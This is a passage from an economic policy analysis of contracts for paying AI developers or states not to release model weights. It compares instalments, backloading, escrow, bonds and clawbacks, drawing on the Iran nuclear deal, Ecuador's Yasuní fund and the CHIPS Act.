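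The parties extended the agreement in July and November 2014, and each side took on further commitments. Iran received about $700 million a month during the extensions. Negotiators finished the full nuclear agreement on 14 July 2015. The Congressional Research Service (2016) reports that on 16 January 2016 the IAEA certified Iran's preparatory work, and the United States, the United Nations and the European Union stopped applying specified sanctions. The instalments thus kept the restraint in place until the full agreement replaced the first one. The full agreement lasted until the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the agreed limits the following year.

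Iran probably complied in 2014 more for the chance of wider relief than for the $4.2 billion. Most of its roughly $100 billion in foreign holdings was still out of its reach, and it would have lost that chance by breaking the interim agreement. The instalments let each side check that the other was still complying while the larger reward was yet to come. A payer that offered only instalments for withholding weights would leave out the larger reward, which was probably the stronger incentive.

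Iran's restraint was also easier to pay for in instalments. If it had resumed enrichment, inspectors would probably have noticed within days or weeks. Iran would still have needed time to make enough material for a bomb, and diluting its enriched uranium lengthened that time. The other governments could therefore have stopped paying while they still had most of what they had paid for. Weights offer no such delay, because a developer that can run a model for its customers can also upload it immediately.

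### Payments that shrink with the forest

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility, which Brazil launched around the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025, divides payments further. It is designed to invest money from governments and private lenders and use the surplus to pay tropical countries about $4 a year for each hectare of standing forest. Under the design at launch, a country that clears a hectare loses the payment for at least 100 hectares that year.

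A country with ten million hectares of forest would receive about $40 million a year. If it cleared 1,000 hectares, it would lose at least $400,000, or 1 per cent of the payment, for felling 0.01 per cent of its forest. The deduction is large enough to matter, but the country would still want the rest of the money. It could reduce the deduction the next year by clearing less.

With a single model, the payer can only keep paying in full or stop. It can withhold at most what it hasn't yet paid, so it can't deduct a hundred times the value of what it has lost. Partial deductions make more sense for a state that has agreed to restrain several laboratories. If the state is paid separately for each of five laboratories, it can lose the payment for one and still have a reason to restrain the other four. However, if the five models are about equally capable, the first release does most of the harm,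 so a deduction of one-fifth would be far too small.

### Risk and a rising price

Instalments set at the minimum are a version of the payment streams that Schwarz and Sonin study. In their model, whether such a stream can keep the peace depends on whether payments strengthen the recipient and whether the two sides are risk-averse, meaning that an extra dollar matters more to them when they have little than when they have a lot.

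- If both sides are neutral about risk, a stream that keeps the peace always exists, even when the payments strengthen the recipient.
- If they are risk-averse but the payments don't strengthen the recipient, such a stream also exists.
- If they are risk-averse and the payments do strengthen the recipient, there may be no such stream.

In the paper's example of failure, war would always give the aggressor 2 units a year more than it currently receives, so the payments must rise by about 0.64 units a year for ever. Each increase hurts a risk-averse payer more than the one before. Even after discounting at a factor of 0.9, each year's loss is about 1.7 times the previous year's, so the payer's total loss has no limit, whereas its loss from a war is limited.

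Payments don't strengthen a model that already exists, so risk aversion alone needn't prevent an agreement not to release it. A risk-averse developer may even accept less than the average gain from release. If release were equally likely to bring it $2 billion or nothing, an average of $1 billion, it might prefer guaranteed instalments worth $800 million. But it would want more if it doubted that the instalments would arrive.

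The danger lies in agreements that cover future models, because the payments may help raise the price of withholding those models. A large government could absorb many such increases, but a payer with a limited budget will find each one harder to afford. A charitable foundation might do better not to start, since it could pay for two models and then be unable to afford the third, more dangerous one.

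### Backloading

An agreement that pays only the minimum is vulnerable after each payment. Backloading makes it more stable by moving money from early instalments to later ones, with interest. The idea comes from the economics of self-enforcing agreements, which last only because each party expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking them.

*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) applies delayed payment to a company that invests in a country whose government can seize the output. If the government receives the same share of profits every year, the company may have to invest less than would be ideal, because the government would be too tempted to seize a larger output. If the company instead delays the government's share but keeps its present value the same, the government is no more tempted now. As the large payments get closer, the government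 has more to lose by seizing the output, so the company can safely invest more. This works as long as the government isn't too risk-averse, since a very risk-averse government would want its income spread evenly.

Investors also hold back their own contributions for this reason. Thomas and Worrall cite Imperial Oil, which cancelled a tar sands project in Canada in 1981 after oil prices fell and the government brought in a new energy programme. When the project resumed, the company planned to invest in six separate stages. One executive explained that the company wanted to make sure the incentives were still there.

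*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) extends the argument to many relationships, including those between employers and workers and between lenders and borrowers. One party, the principal, can leave at the start of any period but always honours the agreement for the current one. The other, the agent, can break the agreement at any time. Ray proves that every efficient agreement of this kind eventually reaches the terms best for the agent. If the parties can freely transfer money, the value of what the agent still expects to receive rises steadily until then. How long this takes depends on bargaining power, and an agent that has all of it gets the best terms from the start.

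The payer corresponds to Ray's principal and the holdout to his agent, but the benefit of delay is different. In both models, delay lets the parties do more together, because the company invests more or the employee works longer hours. A developer can't withhold its weights more thoroughly than it already does, so a payer would gain nothing from backloading if the release gain were perfectly predictable. Backloading is useful here because it builds a cushion against a sudden rise in that gain.

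Suppose the payer withholds a third of each quarterly instalment and pays it at the end of the first year, with interest at 10 per cent a year. The table shows what the holdout would lose by releasing the weights just after each quarter's partial payment, before it receives the withheld money.

| End of quarter | Paid at once | Held back so far, with interest | Release gain | Held back as a share of the gain |
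|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $212 million | $106 million | $707 million | 15% |
| 2 | $150 million | $184 million | $500 million | 37% |
| 3 | $106 million | $241 million | $354 million | 68% |
| 4 | $75 million | $285 million | $250 million | 114% |

With the held-back money, releasing the weights would become the better choice only if the gain from it jumped by at least 37 per cent after the second payment, or 68 per cent after the third. Holding the money back costs the payer nothing in present value if both sides discount at 10 per cent and the holdout is sure of being paid.

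Two gaps remain. On the first day, the holdout has not yet earned anything it could lose, so only a payment above the minimum would protect against an early jump. The cushion also disappears when the payer hands over the $285 million, while the release gain is still $250 million. The payer would do better to hold back part of the balance until the gain is almost gone.

A holdout that needs cash will want more money in return for waiting. If it discounts at 50 per cent a year, the first $106 million has to grow to about $154 million by the end of the year, compared with $114 million at 10 per cent. A start-up may also be unable to pay its staff and suppliers if too much of its income comes later. Ray's model allows for this by including a minimum payment to the agent in each period, which slows the backloading.

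The greater difficulty is that the payer owes the holdout any money it holds back, and the holdout can lose that money if the payer defaults. Thomas and Worrall (2010), in *Dynamic relational contracts with credit constraints*, explain that delaying one party's payments, or backloading, is easiest to justify when the other party can commit to the agreement. When neither can commit, delaying payment to one may give the other a stronger reason to break the agreement later. In their model, at most one party's income is backloaded.

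Schwarz and Sonin's result is less favourable to backloading. Their payer is free to cut the payments to the minimum, so it could erode the cushion as fast as it built up. Backloading therefore needs a payer that has bound itself in some way.

In the late phase of Ray's agreements, the principal makes no further profit, so it is tempted to dismiss the agent and start again with a new one. If it could do this without penalty, no backloaded agreement would survive. A payer can't replace a developer in this way, because another developer's restraint doesn't keep the first one's weights private, but it can stop paying. Ray finds that backloading can survive if other agents see that the principal has cheated and refuse to trust it.

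That protection would be weakest if another developer published an equally capable model. If this happened at the end of the third quarter, the payer would owe the holdout $241 million, and the holdout could no longer threaten release to collect it. Other laboratories would trust the payer less if it refused to pay, but that matters only if it still wants to pay them not to release their models.

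## Holding the money in escrow

The parties can protect deferred payments by putting the money in escrow, where a third party holds it and pays it out or returns it under agreed conditions. This prevents the payer from quietly stopping payment, because it no longer has the money. It also prevents the developer or state being paid from taking the money and then releasing the weights, because it receives each payment only after withholding them.

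With escrow, the payer decides only once whether to pay, when it makes the deposit, while the buyer in Harstad's model decides again in every period. The payer may also delay the deposit, and until it pays in the money, the holdout still has only a promise.

### Whose money is at stake

People sometimes treat escrow, bonds and deferred pay as interchangeable, but they put different people's money at risk.

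- In a payer-funded escrow, the payer deposits the money and the holdout earns it by waiting.
- With a bond, the holdout deposits its own money and loses it if it releases the weights.
- With deferred pay, nobody deposits anything. The payer simply owes the holdout for past restraint.

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed a bond for police officers and other officials who might take bribes. A new officer would deposit a sum equal to what he could gain from misconduct. He would receive the interest as extra salary and get the deposit back when he retired, unless his employer had dismissed him for misconduct.

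If a holdout would gain $1 billion whenever it released the weights, the equivalent bond is also $1 billion. At 10 per cent interest, the bond would earn $100 million a year, the same as the smallest annual payment that would keep the holdout from releasing them. But the holdout would earn this interest on its own money, so it is no reward for signing. A holdout that hasn't signed can keep its money and release the weights, so the payer still has to offer $1 billion in present value.

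A bond provides a margin in case the holdout's gain from releasing the weights rises. Suppose the payer puts $1 billion in escrow and the holdout adds $200 million of its own. The holdout would forfeit $1.2 billion by releasing the weights on the first day, so it would come out ahead only if its gain from release had risen to more than 20 per cent above the payer's $1 billion. Without the bond, the payer would have to provide the extra $200 million itself, and wouldn't get it back.

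Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, asked whether deferred pay can work as well as a bond. Some economists had argued that it can, because an employee who earns little at first and a lot later also has something to lose. In Akerlof and Katz's model, a worker who shirks for a short time dt gains v × dt, and the firm catches him with probability p × dt. If it does, he loses his "trust fund", which is his deferred wages with interest. He works only if the fund is at least v ÷ p.

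Suppose shirking is worth $10,000 a year to a worker and the firm catches shirkers at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the fund has to reach $20,000. If he posts a $20,000 bond, he will work from the first day. With deferred pay, the fund starts empty, so if he could earn $40,000 a year elsewhere and the firm pays him nothing at first, he will shirk for about six months. The firm can prevent this by promising him $20,000 more over his career than he could earn elsewhere.

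Akerlof and Katz assume that the firm is honest. Escrow makes a payer about as trustworthy as that firm, but on the first day a holdout with only the minimum payment still has no reason to prefer waiting. The payer therefore needs to add a premium or obtain a bond. Akerlof and Katz also mention giving new workers easily monitored jobs until their funds have grown. A payer could similarly sign an agreement while a model is still in training and there is nothing to release. If the payer paid for security work during those months and left the money in escrow, the developer would already have something to lose when it finished the model.

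Upfront bonds are rare in employment, as Akerlof and Katz note. A start-up may not have $200 million to spare, and anyone who posts a bond has to trust whoever decides whether it is forfeited. Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) compares such deposits to the hostages that rulers once gave to secure a treaty. A good hostage is valuable to the giver but worth little to the holder, who might otherwise find an excuse to keep it. Money is worth about the same to both, so a forfeited bond shouldn't go to the payer. The parties could instead give it to a fund that repairs vulnerable software, although the payer would then have less reason to investigate a breach.

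### How much to deposit

Take the $1 billion gain that halves every six months, and suppose the payer makes a single payment, X, after two years. By then the gain has fallen to $62.5 million, which the holdout can still collect by releasing the weights the next day. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a dollar today is worth e^0.2, or about $1.221, in two years. Waiting is therefore as good as releasing now when, in millions of dollars,

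X + 62.5 = 1,000 × 1.2214.

This gives a payment of about $1,159 million, or $1.16 billion.

Now suppose the holdout sees a 20 per cent chance, over the full two years, that it will never be paid. The expected payment is 0.8X, so X has to be $1,159 million ÷ 0.8, or about $1.45 billion. An escrow that removed all doubt would save the payer about $290 million. The saving would be smaller if the holdout could foresee a default, because it could then release the weights early instead of waiting the full two years.

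If the gain stayed at $1 billion, a payment of about $221 million would be enough. But the holdout could release the weights the day after being paid and still gain the full $1 billion, so the payer would have bought only a two-year delay.

The deposit can be smaller than the payment because it earns interest. For a payment of $1.16 billion, the payer has to deposit about $949 million if the account earns 10 per cent a year, and about $1.07 billion if it earns 4 per cent. A safe account will probably earn less than the holdout's discount rate, so the payer will have to deposit more than the future payment is worth to the holdout today.

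### Vesting as the gain fades

A single payment after two years leaves the holdout without income until then and with no escrowed money to lose afterwards. A better schedule pays out gradually as the release gain fades. In the schedule below, the agent pays the holdout each sum as it vests, meaning when the holdout's right to it becomes final. The payer deposits $1 billion, which earns 10 per cent a year. From the sixth month on, the agent keeps twice the current release gain in the account and pays out the rest.

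| Time | Release gain | Balance before payout | Payout | Left in escrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | none | $1,000 million |
| 6 months | $500 million | $1,051 million | $51 million | $1,000 million |
| 1 year | $250 million | $1,051 million | $551 million | $500 million |
| 18 months | $125 million | $526 million | $276 million | $250 million |
| 2 years | $62.5 million | $263 million | $138 million | $125 million |

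Each further payout is half the one before. Their total present value is $1 billion, equal to that of the smallest flow. From six months on, the release gain would have to double before releasing the weights became the better choice. There is still no margin on the first day, when a bond would help most.

After each payout, half of the remaining balance is for restraint the holdout has already given, and half is for restraint still to come. After one year, each half is $250 million. If a competitor then publishes an equal model, the agent can give the holdout the half it has earned and return the other half to the payer. With deferred pay, the holdout could not have made the payer hand over the earned half.

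A schedule with fixed dates depends on a forecast of how fast the gain will fade. If the gain took a year to halve instead of six months, the holdout would do best to release the weights just after the two-year payout, gaining $250 million and forfeiting only $125 million. The parties could instead tie the payouts to how closely the best open model approaches the covered one on agreed tests. As with the smallest flow, a slower decline wouldn't require a larger deposit if the account earned the full 10 per cent.

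### Who holds the money and who decides

The escrow agent should be independent of both sides and keep the money separate from its own assets. *Management and Taxation in Environmental Projects* (Villca Pozo and San Lucas Ceballos, 2015) explains how a trust does this under Ecuadorian law. The trust's assets are separate from those of the founder, the trustee and the beneficiary, so none of their creditors can seize them. For most private developers, a commercial bank in a country with reliable courts could serve as the escrow agent.

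Few banks could judge whether a small published model derives from a large secret one. The parties could require both signatures for every payout, but then the payer could stop the payments by not signing. It would be safer for the escrow agent to pay on each due date unless an independent panel has certified a breach. This arrangement suits model weights because an open release is easy to detect. Each side could choose one member of the panel, and those two could choose a third. A government testing institute could run the agreed tests.

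The panel also needs a time limit for complaints. Akerlof and Katz point out that an employer who could hide that it had caught a worker shirking would wait to dismiss him until just before he retired, and so keep his whole fund. A payer that learned of a minor breach, such as an unapproved copy, could likewise delay its complaint until it could reclaim the most money from the account. The parties could agree that the payer must complain within 60 days of learning of a breach.

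After a leak, the agent should return the money for future restraint to the payer and hold the money already earned until the panel rules. The parties need to decide beforehand what happens if the panel can't establish who was responsible.

Suppose a developer secretly stages a leak just after the one-year payout. It would gain at most $250 million from the leak and lose the $250 million for future restraint, so at best it would break even if it kept everything it had earned. If the rule for unexplained leaks took away 40 per cent of the earned money, staging the leak would leave the developer at least $100 million worse off. But a developer whose weights really were stolen would lose the same $100 million. If an inspector had good access logs, fewer leaks would go unexplained, so the parties could set a smaller penalty.

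They also have to decide who gets the interest. Paying it to the holdout as it is earned would help a start-up that needs cash. At 4 per cent, a $1 billion deposit would provide about $40 million a year without reducing the original sum at stake, but later payouts would be smaller than if the interest had stayed in the account.

### When the holdout is a state

A state has to worry that the payer's government will freeze the account, perhaps over something unrelated to AI. In September 2023, $6 billion of Iran's oil revenue moved from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange, and Iran released the American prisoners. The next month, after Hamas attacked Israel, American officials said that they and Qatar had agreed not to let Iran use the money for the time being. The accounts were in a third country, but Qatar had its own reasons to cooperate with the United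 States.

A state that sees a 20 per cent chance of a freeze will want the same $1.45 billion as one that sees a 20 per cent chance of default. An account in dollars is particularly exposed to a freeze, because most large dollar payments pass through American banks. The parties could hold the money in another currency, in a country that depends on neither of them. The payer could also exempt the account from future sanctions, but a later government might revoke the exemption.

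The holdout's best protection is that it can respond to a freeze by releasing the weights. This gives the payer a reason not to freeze the account while the weights are still valuable. The protection weakens as the release gain fades, even though the account may still hold money the state has earned. Paying a state soon after it has earned the money is therefore safer, but it leaves a smaller margin against a sudden rise in the gain.

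Escrow has worked between hostile states when the exchange was quick. In January 1981 the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The Algerian bank could pay out the money once Algeria certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran. Iran completed its side of the bargain within a day, but a state that withholds weights must rely on the account for years.

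### Ecuador's Yasuní fund

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil in the ground in the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) fields of Yasuní National Park, one of the most biologically diverse places in the world. In return, he asked other countries to pay at least half the revenue Ecuador would give up. UNDP's *2012 Annual Report of the Ecuador Yasuní ITT Trust Fund* (2013) put the oil's value at $7.2 billion and Ecuador's target at $3.6 billion by 2023.

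Ecuador and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) set up the fund in August 2010, with UNDP as its administrator. The contract for donors, UNDP's *Standard Administrative Arrangement (SAA) for the Ecuador Yasuni ITT Trust Fund*, directed dollar payments to an account at JPMorgan Chase in New York. Donors who gave more than $50,000 received a certificate from Ecuador for the amount they gave, which earned no interest and had no expiry date. If Ecuador decided to start prospecting for oil in the fields, it had to notify UNDP. UNDP would then wind up the fund, and Ecuador would owe certificate holders their money back.

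These terms gave donors less protection than a true escrow. Ecuador itself declared the trigger, and it had three of the six votes on the steering committee and the casting vote. Donors could settle disputes with UNDP only through dialogue, and UNDP kept its legal immunities. The committee also planned to spend the money on renewable energy, such as hydroelectric plants, instead of keeping it in the account. Mongabay's *An Analysis of the Historic Yasuní Fund Agreement* (2010) warned that it was unclear whether Ecuador would have to refund money the fund had already spent.

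Ecuador had promised to refund donors if the fund didn't reach $100 million by the end of 2011. In July of that year, pledges totalled only $1.4 million, according to Global Issues' *ECUADOR* (2011). By December donors had paid in about $2.6 million, but Correa continued the scheme and set a new target of $291 million a year, according to PR Newswire's *President Correa Gives Ecuador's Yasuni-ITT Initiative a Positive Evaluation* (2012). In August 2012 his negotiators told the committee that they had mobilised over $117 million. About $61 million of this was commitments, $51 million was technical cooperation that bypassed the fund, and only $5.45 million was in the account.

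Correa ended the scheme by decree on 15 August 2013, saying that the world had failed Ecuador. The UNDP fund and a smaller national one had together received $13.3 million, or 0.37 per cent of the target, according to Ecuador Times. UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window*, the fund's accounts to the end of 2014, shows that the UNDP fund had received $10.6 million, returned $8.6 million to contributors and spent about $0.7 million on fees and other costs, leaving $1.3 million.

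The fund failed to raise enough money, but its refund mechanism returned most of what it did raise. This was an easy test of refunds, because the fund had not yet transferred any money to projects and Ecuador itself announced the change of policy. If the fund had raised billions and spent them on power stations, the refunds would have depended on Ecuador's treasury.

Ecuador left the oil in the ground for six years and received almost nothing for it, like an owner waiting for Harstad's buyer. Many countries would have benefited from its restraint, and each could leave the others to pay. Donors also had reason to doubt Ecuador. Villca Pozo and San Lucas Ceballos argue that the government damaged its credibility by always keeping a "Plan B" to drill. A spokesman for Germany's development ministry said Correa alone was responsible for the failure. Yet without some prospect of drilling, donors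 would have had nothing to pay for. A laboratory that prepares a launch while negotiating over payment could face the same suspicion.

The gain from drilling had also risen. Villca Pozo and San Lucas Ceballos put the oil's net present value at about $18.3 billion, two and a half times the original estimate. Even if donors had paid the full $3.6 billion, Ecuador could have drilled, refunded them without interest and still made a large profit.

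Ecuador began pumping oil from the fields in 2016. In August 2023, 58.95 per cent of voters chose to stop, and the constitutional court gave the government a year to remove the equipment. The government closed the first of 247 wells in August 2024, according to Morales's *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero* (2024). That month, Valencia's *Most viable shutdown scenario for Ecuador Yasuni block to take five years-document* reported that officials considered a closure over five years and five months most viable. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered an immediate halt in March 2025, but the government let production continue, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador* (2026). Oil was still flowing in September 2026, according to Amazon Watch's *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026).

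## Taking money back after a release

Escrow protects only money the holdout has not yet received. A start-up will need some of it for salaries and computing power while it waits, so a payer can't keep it all in escrow. A clawback is a right to recover money already paid if the recipient breaks the agreement. Like any penalty for a release, it has to deter the holdout in advance, because repayment doesn't retrieve the weights.

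### What a clawback adds

Let M(t) be the total the payer has handed over by time t, q the chance of recovering money after a release, s the share recovered if the claim succeeds, and D the delay in years. The clawback's deterrent value, meaning what the holdout expects to lose through it in present value, is

K(t) = M(t) × q × s × e^(−rD).

A holdout that releases now can expect G(t) − K(t), so the restraint condition becomes

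V(t) ≥ G(t) − K(t).

Suppose, in the example of the $1 billion gain that halves every six months, that the payer pays the smallest flow continuously and has a 30 per cent chance of immediately recovering everything it has paid.

| Time since start | Paid so far | Expected repayment | Release gain | Repayment as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | $1,000 million | 0% |
| 3 months | $314 million | $94 million | $707 million | 13% |
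| 6 months | $536 million | $161 million | $500 million | 32% |
| 1 year | $804 million | $241 million | $250 million | 96% |
| 2 years | $1,005 million | $302 million | $62.5 million | 482% |

The smallest flow keeps V(t) equal to G(t), so the clawback adds a margin. After three months, a rise of more than 13 per cent in the release gain would make the holdout publish. After a year, the gain would have to nearly double. Clawbacks are therefore weakest when the gain from release is greatest. On the first day the payer has nothing to recover, and by the time the expected repayment roughly matches the gain, the gain has fallen by three-quarters.

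If the gain stays at $1 billion, the clawback adds very little. The payer hands over $100 million in the first year, so the expected repayment is $30 million, or 3 per cent of the gain.

A clawback also doesn't make a single upfront payment workable. The expected repayment would match the $1 billion gain only if the payer paid about $3.3 billion, which is more than the $3 billion harm assumed in several earlier examples.

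Delay weakens the threat further. If recovery takes two years, the present value of the expected repayment after the first year falls from $241 million to just under $200 million for a holdout that discounts at 10 per cent, and to about $89 million for one that discounts at 50 per cent. Charging interest from the day of the release would offset the delay if the interest rate matched the holdout's discount rate, but a start-up short of cash may discount at a higher rate than any court would award in interest.

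### The CHIPS Act's technology clawback

The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip production in the United States, has a clawback intended to limit the spread of technology. Under the Department of Commerce's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the government can reclaim a company's subsidy if the company knowingly does joint research with a foreign entity of concern, or licenses technology to one, and the research or licence relates to technology that the department has identified as a national security concern. Foreign entities of concern include companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

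The department can recover the full amount of the award, which becomes a debt to the US government. The prohibition lasts for the term of the award. An earlier draft set it at ten years, the period for a separate clawback that applies to companies that expand chip production in those countries. If a sister company or other related entity does something the recipient is prohibited from doing, the department can recover up to the full amount. *Frequently Asked Questions* from NIST, which runs the programme, says there will be no exemptions, though the department may agree to other measures that reduce the risk.

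An agreement on weights could copy the rule on related entities to prevent a laboratory from having a sister company publish the model. But it would need a different trigger, because the CHIPS rules define joint research as work by two or more parties and licensing as an agreement with another party. A company that posted its know-how online would seem to do neither.

The law firm Crowell & Moring (2023) called the standard for the technology clawback "amorphous". The department declined to define "relates to" in the rules, although it suggested a reasonable interpretation. A vague trigger may make a cautious company avoid anything that might count as a breach, but it also makes it easier for the payer to allege one.

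The government does not appear to have publicly used the technology clawback. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) found no chip plant award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced by July 2026. This could mean that the threat deters breaches, that breaches are hard to detect, or that the government would rather not enforce the rule.

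The government's handling of the programme's other conditions suggests that it is willing to relax them. Each project has a completion date, and a company that misses it may have to repay money. *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, says that one company negotiated later dates for two projects. In August 2025 the government dropped Intel's unmet milestones as part of a deal that gave the government 9.9 per cent of the company's shares.

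A government that still wants a chip plant has a reason to be patient about recovering money from the company building it. Once a model's weights are released, the payer can no longer prevent their release, so it has less reason to forgive the debt. But the developer or state that released them could offer to withhold its next model's weights if the payer dropped its claim.

The government also relies heavily on money it has not yet paid. By April 2026 it had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded in direct funding, mostly after companies completed milestones or incurred agreed costs. Holding back the rest gives it leverage over recipients without having to recover money.

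### Forfeited payments and penalties

Courts may also look more favourably on withholding money than on trying to take it back. In January 2024, in Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie, the Delaware Supreme Court considered a partnership agreement that let the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald withhold payments it otherwise owed to former partners who competed with it. The provision lasted four years, according to JD Supra.

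A lower court had refused to enforce it. According to the law firm Proskauer, that court applied the reasonableness test used for non-compete clauses, which bar someone from working for a rival, and for liquidated damages, sums fixed in advance as compensation for a breach. Courts generally refuse to enforce such a sum if it is large enough to act as a penalty.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision. According to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Forfeiture-for-Competition Provision in Limited Partnership Agreement* (2024), the court held that the reasonableness test didn't apply because the provision was neither a non-compete clause nor a liquidated damages clause. The partners could choose between competing and collecting the money. Epstein Becker Green reports that the court applied this "employee choice" reasoning, and that such agreements can still be challenged for unconscionability,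 bad faith or other extraordinary circumstances.

The difference between a conditional payment and a penalty is partly one of form, since losing $10 million due next month hurts about as much as repaying $10 million received last month. But a penalty requires someone to pay for breaking a promise, whereas a conditional payment never becomes due if the condition fails. A court can also uphold the condition without forbidding anyone to do anything, which matters for weights because an American court would probably be reluctant to order a developer not to publish them.

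An agreement could say that the developer remains free to publish but earns each payment only if the weights are still private on the due date. A clawback is harder to present as a condition for earning payment, because if a developer withholds its weights for a year and then releases them, a demand for all $804 million back includes money for months when the weights were private. The agreement could instead call each payment an advance, which the developer may keep only if it withholds the weights for another year.

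Delaware's courts might accept this. In LKQ v. Rutledge, decided in December 2024, the state's Supreme Court extended its earlier reasoning beyond partnerships to a company that wanted a former employee to repay the proceeds of shares he had already received. But both rulings concern people who left a business and competed with it, and courts elsewhere may rule differently. The payer could strengthen its position by keeping the repayment in proportion to the harm it expects from a release.

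### Money already spent

The 30 per cent chance in the example might be the product of an 80 per cent chance of proving that the holdout was responsible, a 75 per cent chance of then winning in court, and a 50 per cent chance of finding enough assets to cover the debt. If collection were certain, the overall chance would rise to 60 per cent, but the expected repayment after three months would still be only $188 million, against a release gain of $707 million.

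The holdout may already have spent the money. In August 2025 the Department of Commerce cancelled a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a non-profit organisation that ran a chip research centre. The department said the agreement was void because Natcast's creation had broken federal law, so it did not rely on the technology clawback. According to GAO, the department reclaimed most of what it had paid, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for expenses such as leases. A laboratory that had spent its payments on salaries and electricity would have much less left to recover.

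Collateral is the best way to secure repayment, because it gives the payer a legal claim on particular assets that ranks ahead of other creditors' claims. The chips that a laboratory buys with the payments would work as collateral for a while. If $300 million of chips lost a third of their value each year, they would still be worth about $133 million after two years. The model itself is poor collateral, since few people will pay much for weights that everyone can download. Shares in the laboratory are unreliable too, because their value depends on how the release affects its business.

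A claim against an insolvent start-up may return some money without deterring anyone. Suppose a start-up has received $804 million from the payer, has only $100 million of assets left, and owes $196 million to other lenders. Its shareholders can already expect nothing. If it releases the weights and the payer's claim ranks equally with the other debts, every creditor gets 10% of what it is owed. The payer recovers about $80 million, all of which would otherwise have gone to the other lenders. The people who decided on the release lose nothing by it, and they may hope that the publicity will attract a new investor.

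The payer can ask for a guarantee from someone who would still have money, such as a parent company or a large investor. A guarantor with a seat on the board also has a reason to stop the release and some power to do so. An insurer could provide the guarantee, but then the developer may lose little beyond higher premiums, so the guarantee would compensate the payer but might do little to deter a release.

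### States and foreign assets

A state is usually immune from lawsuits in another country's courts. It can waive this immunity in the agreement, but winning a judgment does not ensure payment, because the law separately protects much state property, including warships and embassies, from seizure.

Argentina's creditors had trouble collecting after it defaulted on its debts in 2001, even though many held bonds in which it had waived its immunity. In 2012 the hedge fund NML Capital persuaded a court in Ghana to detain the Libertad, an Argentine naval training ship, but an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release it. The creditors did better with an American court order that stopped Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it paid them as well. Argentina settled in 2016, after a new government took office and wanted to borrow abroad again.

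A payer dealing with a state should therefore ask it to waive immunity from lawsuits and seizure, and to name the assets that the payer may take. Set-off, which means deducting the debt from money the payer owes the state for other reasons, may be more useful because it often doesn't require a foreign court. A payer that buys $200 million of goods a year from the state, for instance, could recover $804 million in about four years. But the state might stop selling, and a hostile state may do little business with the payer. The United States could in theory withhold interest on Treasury bonds that another government holds, but the damage to its reputation as a borrower would probably cost it more than it recovered.

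A private developer has no immunity of its own, but its assets may be in a country whose courts will not enforce a foreign judgment. Arbitration helps, because more than 170 countries, including the United States, China and France, have joined the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitral awards. A court can still refuse on public policy grounds, and might well do so if its government had encouraged the release.

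A guarantee from a bank in a third country avoids the developer's home courts. Under a standby letter of credit, the bank pays as soon as it receives the agreed documents, such as an independent panel's finding of breach, and then recovers the money from the developer. But the bank will probably want the developer to deposit security first. A fully secured clawback may therefore tie up nearly as much of the developer's money as an escrow would, leaving less for the salaries and computing power that money was meant to fund.

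### Disputed leaks and opportunistic claims

Even if the holdout has plenty of money, the payer may be unable to prove that the holdout caused a leak deliberately. The CHIPS rules make knowledge easier to prove by defining "knowingly" to include awareness of a high probability, which the Department of Commerce may infer from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts. A similar definition would cover a laboratory that ignored repeated warnings about its security.

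A partial penalty for unexplained leaks, like the one suggested for escrow, would help here too. Suppose the payer could prove that a leak was staged only one time in five, and the holdout had to repay all the money in those cases and a quarter of it otherwise. The partial penalty would double the expected repayment from 20 to 40 per cent of the money paid, before allowing for difficulties in court or in collecting.

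The payer may also misuse the clause. After two years in the $1 billion example, it has paid about $1,005 million, and the gain from release has fallen to $62.5 million. If it then persuaded a court that the holdout had committed a minor breach, it might recover all of that money after receiving nearly all the restraint it wanted. A holdout that saw a 10 per cent chance of losing all its payments this way would want about $1.11 billion in present value instead of $1 billion.

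A time limit on repayment removes most of this temptation. If the payer can reclaim only what it paid in the previous 12 months, the amount it can reclaim after two years falls from $1,005 million to about $201 million. At a 30 per cent chance of recovery, the holdout would still expect to lose about $60 million by releasing the weights, or 96 per cent of its remaining gain. This proportion stays the same from the first year onwards if the gain keeps halving every six months. If the gain faded more slowly, the parties would need a longer limit to keep the same proportion.

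As with escrow, an independent panel should decide whether there has been a breach. Under the CHIPS rules, the department that pays a company also decides whether the company has breached its agreement, reconsiders that decision if the company objects, and can suspend further payments after its initial decision. Few developers would want to give a payer that much control, particularly after an election. Engadget's *Trump administration reportedly eyes renegotiating CHIPS Act awards* relays a Reuters report that the new administration planned to renegotiate some of its predecessor's awards and indicated that it would delay some scheduled payments. GAO counts 14 companies that agreed to amendments between January 2025 and April 2026, though many of the changes were minor.

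An independent panel would not have protected Natcast, because the department claimed that the agreement was invalid, not that Natcast had broken it. A developer dealing with a government should therefore ask for a law that specifically authorises the payments, and for a term that lets it keep what it has earned if the agreement is later found to be void.

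## Giving or withholding each new model generation

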